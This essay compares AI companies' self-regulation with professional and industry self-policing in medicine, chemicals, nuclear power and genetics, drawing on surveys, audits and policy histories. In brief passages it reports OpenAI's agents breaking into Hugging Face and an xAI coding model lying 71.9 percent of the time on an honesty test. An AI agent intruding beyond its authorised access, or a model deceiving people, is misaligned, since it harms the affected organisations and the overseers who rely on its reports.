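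A friendly workplace did not always encourage people to speak up either. Trust made some engineers feel safe enough to object, but others found it harder to challenge a boss they liked. One said that working remotely had made it easier to object because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Close ties among colleagues can thus make a tester more or less willing to raise problems. Few engineers acted together. Only one interviewee mentioned the possibility of a union, and he had been trying to organise one alone.

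### What developers think they owe the public

Professional codes assume that members see certain duties as part of the job. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers about the ethics of their occupation and reports significant gaps between how they saw themselves and what they experienced at work. They had some authority to intervene in the systems they were building, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. A developer who regards the choice of test data as purely technical is unlikely to consult a code of ethics about it.

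Avnoon, Kotliar and Rivnai-Bahir, in *Contextualizing the ethics of algorithms* (2023), interviewed 60 data scientists in Israel and found that they commonly treated ethics as a personal matter, an obstacle to progress, or something to sell. The researchers traced these attitudes to engineering culture and thought they might eventually develop into a formal professional ethos. If ethics is a personal matter, though, a data scientist has no particular reason to criticise a colleague's work or to expect colleagues' support after refusing a task. Davis's idea of a code as an agreement among professionals depends on those professionals believing that they share duties.

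Some developers feel a strong duty to do good work. One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed considered software quality "the core of ethics", because an unreliable product makes the company's claims about it misleading. This sense of duty may be a better basis for safety testing than a general appeal to the public good. A tester who takes pride in careful measurement has a reason to object to a four-day test, even without having read the ACM code.

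### Surveys of researchers and developers

Interviews can explain why someone stayed silent, but surveys are better for measuring how common silence is, provided the respondents resemble the people who did not answer. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. A majority wanted machine-learning institutions to review research for possible harms before publication.

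Scientific organisations were the survey's closest category to a professional body, so the result suggests that such a body would start with some goodwill. But researchers who trust an organisation may not obey it when their employer disagrees. About one in six of the invited researchers responded, and they did so before companies had published frontier safety policies.

A more recent survey, reported in Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), found that most of the Silicon Valley developers surveyed recognised that their products had the power to affect civil liberties and political debate. The developers often faced ethical dilemmas and pressure from their superiors. IT Brew gives figures from what appears to be the same survey, which the research firm RIWI carried out in 2024. More than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their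 current company, and 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties".

That figure is higher than the one for the Volkswagen vignette, but the questions were very different. A security feature that monitors citizens may be legal, and some respondents may have thought it justified. The answers still suggest that employers can find developers for many controversial projects.

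Relying on developers' consciences also means relying on values that other people may not share. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) concluded from existing studies and new data that AI developers' values and political outlook differ significantly from the wider public's. Deng and colleagues describe an earlier comparison, which found that the public was more likely than practitioners to prioritize safety and privacy. A code written only by developers might therefore give safety less weight than the public would want.

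### Reporting channels at frontier AI companies

Researchers know much less about staff at frontier AI companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report that described significant concerns among workers at leading AI companies. Whether such workers report their concerns depends partly on whether they know how to and trust the people they would tell.

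The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, interviewed current and former staff of AI companies about internal reporting. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025), it concluded that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One person felt uncomfortable asking about the procedure. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, and it was campaigning for companies to publish their policies, so the interviews show that some staff distrust these systems but not how common that distrust is.

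Companies have since become more open about their whistleblowing policies. When AIWI began its campaign in the summer of 2025, only OpenAI, of six companies, had published its policy. Anthropic later decided to publish its own, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind still had no public policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and prohibits retaliation. A published policy lets staff check the rules without asking a manager, but they may still doubt that the company will follow them.

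AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns they might raise, which channels they know about and what would stop them from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report, but there appear to be no public figures yet on how many staff at frontier AI companies trust their reporting channels.

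The survey shows how hard such figures are to collect. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so AIWI needs other ways to exclude impostors. It plans to ask questions only insiders could answer and to monitor how people complete the form. In the invitation, AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion". An employee who already fears exposure might notice the contradiction and decide not to take part.

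### Who answers, and what they can discuss

Confidentiality agreements keep some people out of these studies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to obtain their 25 interviews, and many declined because of such agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists further reasons why employees might censor themselves when outsiders examine a company's compliance. Staff may benefit financially from a release, and written evidence that the company knew about a danger could be used against it in court.

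Self-selection can distort survey results in either direction. Widder and colleagues invited people who had had ethical concerns, and warned that their survey could not show how common any concern was. Suppose that 20 percent of a company's staff distrust its reporting channel. If those employees are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey, 43 percent of respondents will express distrust. If fear makes them only a third as likely to answer, the figure will be 8 percent.

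Most of the studies also concern fairness, privacy or explainability rather than catastrophic risk. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace of work and the stakes may create different pressures. A frontier safety tester may have advantages that the ethics workers of 2019 lacked, including a written threshold, a required report and a named executive who must decide. But biased products often draw complaints soon after release, which employees can cite when they ask for more time. A company that cuts short its tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons may see no consequences for years, leaving its testers with little evidence to show a sceptical manager.

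## Self-regulation in medicine, chemicals, nuclear power and genetics

Doctors, chemical companies, nuclear plant operators and geneticists have all tried to regulate their own dangerous work, for long enough that researchers can compare the results. About a third of American doctors who knew of an unfit colleague did not report them. Chemical companies in a voluntary programme cut their pollution no faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer accidents. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants thoroughly, and geneticists once stopped a class of experiments at the request of eleven colleagues.

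### Doctors who know of an unfit colleague

The American Medical Association's code requires doctors to report colleagues who are unfit to practise, and many states make this a legal duty. For *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible doctors replied.

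Of the doctors surveyed, 64 percent completely agreed that doctors should report every colleague who is incompetent or significantly impaired, for example by alcohol or illness. Seventeen percent, or 309 doctors, had personally known of such a colleague at their own workplace in the previous three years. Of these, 67 percent had reported the most recent case to a hospital, professional society or other authority.

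The two figures are close, but they describe different groups, so the survey does not show whether the doctors who accepted the duty were the ones who acted on it. Some results suggest that a doctor's position mattered as well as their beliefs. Doctors from underrepresented minorities accepted the duty about as often as others, but among doctors who knew of a case, only 47 percent of those from underrepresented minorities reported it, compared with 68 percent of the rest. DesRoches and colleagues suspected that doctors from underrepresented minorities felt more exposed to retaliation, but the 47 percent figure is based on only 27 doctors.

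The workplace also made a large difference. About three-quarters of doctors in hospitals and medical schools reported the colleague, but only 44 percent of those who worked alone or with one partner did. This fits Freidson's expectation that doctors control one another best where they work side by side. Doctors in small practices may not know how to report a colleague, or may fear losing referrals from other doctors.

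The most common reason for staying silent, given by 19 percent of the 309 doctors, was that they believed someone else was dealing with the problem. Fifteen percent thought nothing would happen, and 12 percent feared retribution. The first reason is especially damaging to a system that relies on individual reports. If three doctors know about a colleague and each independently has a 67 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.33³, or about 96 percent. But if each assumes that another has already reported the colleague, all three may stay silent.

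The true share of doctors who fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues is probably higher, because people tend to under-report their own failings. But some of the colleagues accused of incompetence may have been competent doctors who disagreed about a diagnosis. Matthew Wynia, an ethicist at the American Medical Association, called the figures "jarring", according to Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues*.

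Professional attitudes may have more influence on routine checks, which do not require anyone to accuse a colleague. The European survey *Measuring Professionalism in Medicine and Nursing* found that doctors and nurses who were more committed to professional values took part in more reviews of medical records and assessments of competence. This was only a correlation, but it is a reason for an AI company to make it routine for a second tester to repeat part of every evaluation.

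### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy.

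The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. Four years later the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described how little the programme demanded. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. The association had never expelled a company for failing to comply, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

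To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox examined the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. By this measure, companies with unusually high emissions were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after joining.

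A stricter analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect either way, but few companies joined or left during the period, so an effect would have been hard to detect. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had done harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over these years, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions. King and Lenox called this kind of membership a "smoke screen", because it made careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders.

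Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If the companies with the hardest pollution problems joined in search of help, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company may as well join Responsible Care, since it has to pay for part of the work anyway. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so they could use it to estimate how membership affected pollution there. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to the other.

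The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was reducing its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled about four years of reductions. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no change on average and increases of 7 to 9 percent in some calculations. The size of the increase depends on the data and method, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

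### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same economists reached a different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66.

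The larger estimate is less certain than it looks. In their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The benefit appeared only after they used a statistical model to estimate how many accidents members would have had without the programme. The effect on all accidents was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

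The programme reduced the accidents most closely related to its codes by an estimated 5.75 per 100 plants, which is more than the estimated reduction in all accidents. Both estimates could be right only if the programme also caused accidents of other kinds. It is more likely that the estimates are imprecise, because the data included only 304 accidents.

If the difference between accidents and pollution is real, the companies' own interests are a good explanation. An explosion injures a company's workers, destroys its equipment and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Managers can reduce the risk fairly cheaply by being more careful, and workers have a strong reason to cooperate. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give both the higher benefit and the lower cost as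 reasons, but their data cannot separate the two, so companies may be willing to prevent accidents mainly because it is cheap.

Some AI failures resemble accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suffered the consequences within weeks and tightened its monitoring. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is more like pollution, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company. If the comparison holds, voluntary rules will work better against agents that damage a company's own systems than against misuse by customers.

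In 2005, the chemical industry began requiring members to obtain certification from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking whether waste has fallen.

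The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Without figures for non-members, this fall could again reflect an industry-wide trend.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

People who want AI companies to regulate themselves more strictly often point to nuclear power. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before leaving in 2026, has called for nuclear-style care. The American nuclear industry adopted its present system of self-regulation after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to strict government rules. That December, the companies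 that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's methods in 2011, while looking for a model for offshore drilling. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. Inspectors watched operators deal with simulated problems and examined how the plant maintained its equipment and corrected its mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want staff to concentrate on ticking boxes.

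INPO kept the results from the public, but once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the problem at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

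This procedure put pressure on the person who controlled the plant's budget. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, told reporters that he always knew what was going on at its nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. He considered INPO "80 percent more serious" than any other organisation he was involved with (Claims Journal, 2010). A similar meeting at an AI company would make the chief executive answer for a shortened test that now concerns only a few people several levels below.

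Financial incentives reinforced the pressure. American nuclear companies insure their plants through a jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all reactors must contribute, and the bill can exceed $100 million per reactor. Another meltdown might also have turned the public against nuclear power. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared risk and judged that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful.

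Peer pressure alone did not always work. For years, INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its managers to fix the problems. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a damning assessment of management at the company that ran the plant, and the company's two most senior executives left within months.

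Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO handled most problems in private, but could alert the NRC if a company refused to act. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Chief executives therefore had a reason to take a private warning seriously even if they did not care what their colleagues thought.

### How much credit INPO deserves

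American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by 2010. Executives credit INPO with much of this improvement. The evidence for its effect is weaker in one respect than the evidence on Responsible Care, because every nuclear company joined INPO at about the same time and researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Stricter NRC regulation after the accident and operators' decades of added experience may also explain part of the improvement.

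By 2002, the nuclear industry had been inspecting itself through INPO for more than two decades, but the inspections did not prevent a near disaster that year at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin layer of metal. Lochbaum (2017) writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

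A regulator can also come to rely on the organisation it is supposed to back up. In the mid-1980s, the NRC considered whether to assess how well companies managed their plants, but it left the matter largely to INPO, partly to avoid friction with the industry, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). This spared the NRC a difficult task, but it meant that nobody outside the industry was checking one of the main causes of accidents.

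### From a letter in Science to the rules on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. A biologist at another laboratory heard about the plan and called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

Within two years, other scientists had found much easier ways to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science, asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had considered the risks. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The request had no legal force, but no one is known to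 have broken the moratorium.

Several circumstances helped. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Some of the letter's signers had invented the techniques and would have gained most by going ahead, so others could not easily dismiss them as jealous rivals. The signers also asked for a delay of months, not a permanent ban.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Some wanted to resume work without restrictions. On the third evening, lawyers warned them that they and their universities might have to pay damages if someone fell ill. The next day, a large majority agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for riskier experiments. Some experiments would require sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers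 would not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, turned the scientists' voluntary agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to set up biosafety committees. Most of the scientists needed NIH money, and those who broke the rules could lose their grants.

Some researchers soon broke the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other laboratories to copy the gene for insulin and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with altered DNA without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division.

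The NIH could withdraw grants as a penalty for breaking its guidelines, but this did not affect companies that paid for their own research. Many of these companies followed the guidelines voluntarily while Congress considered a law that would have covered everyone. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on all laboratories in the city. Most AI research at frontier companies is also privately funded, so no public funder can stop it by withdrawing a grant.

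The early fears proved exaggerated, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of the 1970s. Asilomar therefore provides little evidence that waiting prevented a disaster, but it is good evidence that competing scientists can agree to wait and keep their word. Its participants also dealt with risks that nobody could yet measure, as AI companies must when they set a threshold for an ability that no model has shown.

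### What the successes had in common

Nuclear operators and, after 1976, government-funded geneticists had four things in common: someone checked their work, violators faced a serious penalty, one member's failure threatened the others, and a public authority could step in. The table compares them with doctors, chemical companies and frontier AI companies in the United States.

| | Who checks the work | Heaviest penalty | Who else suffers from a failure | Public authority |
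|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Colleagues who choose to report | Loss of licence | Mainly the patient | State medical boards |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Neighbours, and the industry's reputation | Regulators who enforced the law but not the codes |
| Nuclear operators | INPO and staff from other companies | Shutdown | Every nuclear company | The NRC |
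| Geneticists with NIH grants | University biosafety committees | Loss of grants | The whole field | The NIH |
| Frontier AI companies | Their own staff and outside testers they invite | Under California's SB 53, a fine of up to $1 million | The public, and to some extent other AI companies | State authorities |

No single condition seems to be enough to make self-regulation work. Doctors can lose their licences, but the system often depends on a colleague willing to report them. Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect and later had outside auditors, but the auditors made no measurable difference. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's performance and have no stake in the result. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that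 effective programmes also give members a place to negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

These four histories cannot prove which conditions are necessary, because the nuclear industry had all of them at once. They do suggest that AI is weakest on independent inspection. Outside testers examine some frontier models, but usually at the company's invitation and on its timetable. INPO, by contrast, inspects nuclear plants every two years, whether or not their managers find it convenient. In the invented case of Hanna, the safety tester, an inspector who compared her test plan with her records would notice the missing eleven days even if she did not complain.

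The penalties are weaker still, since the fines under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. No American regulator stations inspectors at AI laboratories the way the NRC does at nuclear plants. An AI company can also comply by lowering its own standard, whereas a nuclear operator that did so would still have to satisfy the NRC.

AI companies share a fate to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws or public hostility on all of them. But its competitors might also gain customers, and each could argue that its own model was safer. Electricity customers in Ohio cannot compare reactors in this way after an accident in Pennsylvania.

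### The objection that AI companies are rivals

When the nuclear companies founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in their own regions at prices that regulators set, so one company lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list this lack of competition among the reasons for INPO's success. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and a few months' lead can be very valuable.

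Peer inspection would therefore be awkward. A tester on loan from Google DeepMind would learn about OpenAI's unreleased models and could delay their launch by exaggerating a danger. If chief executives met to discuss whose model was unsafe, antitrust lawyers might also see the meeting as an agreement to hold back products. The Oil & Gas Journal raised similar objections to copying INPO in offshore drilling, where companies also worry about antitrust law and trade secrets.

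The nuclear industry later became more competitive, which allows a partial test. After states restructured their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at unsold reactors, and found that safety improved after the sales while output rose.

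Hausman's result is good evidence against the claim that commercial pressure always makes companies less careful. It is less reassuring about AI, because a nuclear company earns money when its reactor runs without interruption, which good maintenance makes more likely, while an AI company often earns more by releasing a model sooner, and careful testing takes time. Incentives differed in a similar way in the chemical industry, where companies had more to gain from preventing accidents than from preventing pollution.

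Some parts of the nuclear system would still work among rivals. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor could check each company under strict confidentiality and share lessons without naming the company, as INPO does. AI developers would also find it easier than chemical companies to notice a free rider, because there are fewer of them. METR lists twelve developers with safety policies, while the chemical association has about 180 members.

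A law like the Price-Anderson Act could give AI companies a financial interest in one another's safety, but an example with invented numbers suggests that the interest might be modest. If twelve companies had to share the cost of any disaster equally, and one of them had a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected cost to each company would be 0.01 × $10 billion ÷ 12, or about $8 million a year. That would be a good reason to help pay for inspectors, but it would not persuade a company to give up a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The inspectors would still need a public authority that could stop a launch.

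## Records of how AI companies kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have no equivalent of INPO, so outsiders checking whether they keep their promises must rely mainly on what the companies publish. Those who have checked found that the companies best kept the promises that also suited them commercially. Since 2025, the largest developers have loosened the promises that could have forced them to stop work on a model.

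### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting on what they could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked these commitments against the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the others.

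The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps market the models. They did worst at protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model without its owner's safeguards. The average on that commitment was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

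The companies had also promised to empower their trust and safety teams. A company earned this point if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned it. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest total scores but did not publish enough to show that their safety staff had either.

A zero meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing details of a security system might help thieves. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Eight companies got full marks for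 watermarking, a way of labelling AI-generated images and sound, largely because they made no models that produced either. The average would fall to about 50 percent without those points.

Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed, so the results do not show whether the promises changed their behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments better fit the early signatories' existing practices. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent and the other companies 41 percent. The forum's record looks better than that of Responsible Care, but the forum's members build frontier models and so have more to publish about them.

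### Grades for safety policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to early June 2026. The four companies that also appear in the earlier audit finished in nearly the same order:

| Company | Score on 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Grade for safety policy (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
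|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | C- | D+ |

xAI received a D for its safety policy, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without having published a policy, largely because of the rules that China imposes on them.

The reviewers said that even the better policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

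Each reviewer chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to give little weight to the difference between a C and a C+. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

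Reviewers can learn more by examining a company's reasoning than by grading its documents. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating AI research, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. Anthropic's policy did not yet require an outside review of its models, so the company could have declined one.

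### Late reports and narrow readings

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety policies and follow them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without the usual safety report. Google called the release experimental and published the report some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

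Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, describes several later disputes. One involved xAI, which published a full safety policy in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. Under the policy, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replied that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models often do.

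Google's policy requires new tests when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests covered it, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

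The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against a model with this rating pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but said that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, considered the wording unambiguous.

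In all these cases the company decided that its rule did not cover the model. Some of these decisions may have been right, but nobody outside the company could tell before the release. The Midas Project looks for violations and does not count releases that followed the rules, so its cases cannot show how often companies break their promises.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last, and Anthropic promised to move up a level when a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic hoped that the policy would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launch, encourage competitors to adopt similar rules, and give governments a clear signal when a model became dangerous.

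In February 2026 Anthropic reported mixed results from its policy. It had built filters that block material on chemical and biological weapons to meet the policy's third level of safeguards, which it put into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But the thresholds had not given governments a clear signal. Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials were more informative but took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

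Two of Anthropic's revisions eased a requirement at about the time it began to matter. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level, Anthropic amended that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and described the revision as minor. The second revision changed a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already promised to write risk reports for its newest models, so outsiders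 lost less information than the change might suggest.

Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was competition, but it also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. It cited RAND's judgment, in a report, that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The old promise had exceptions, though many readers took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. According to GovAI, the first policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where any competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

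Some critics objected less to the new policy than to the breaking of the old one. Mowshowitz wrote in a blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. When Karnofsky defended the change in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

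GovAI's first reaction to the change was negative too, but it came to see openly dropping the promise as the best of Anthropic's three options. The company could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the added danger from its own models. GovAI still thought Anthropic could have made some easy promises without waiting for competitors, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on safety. It added that a company that blames competition for its retreat should campaign harder for regulation.

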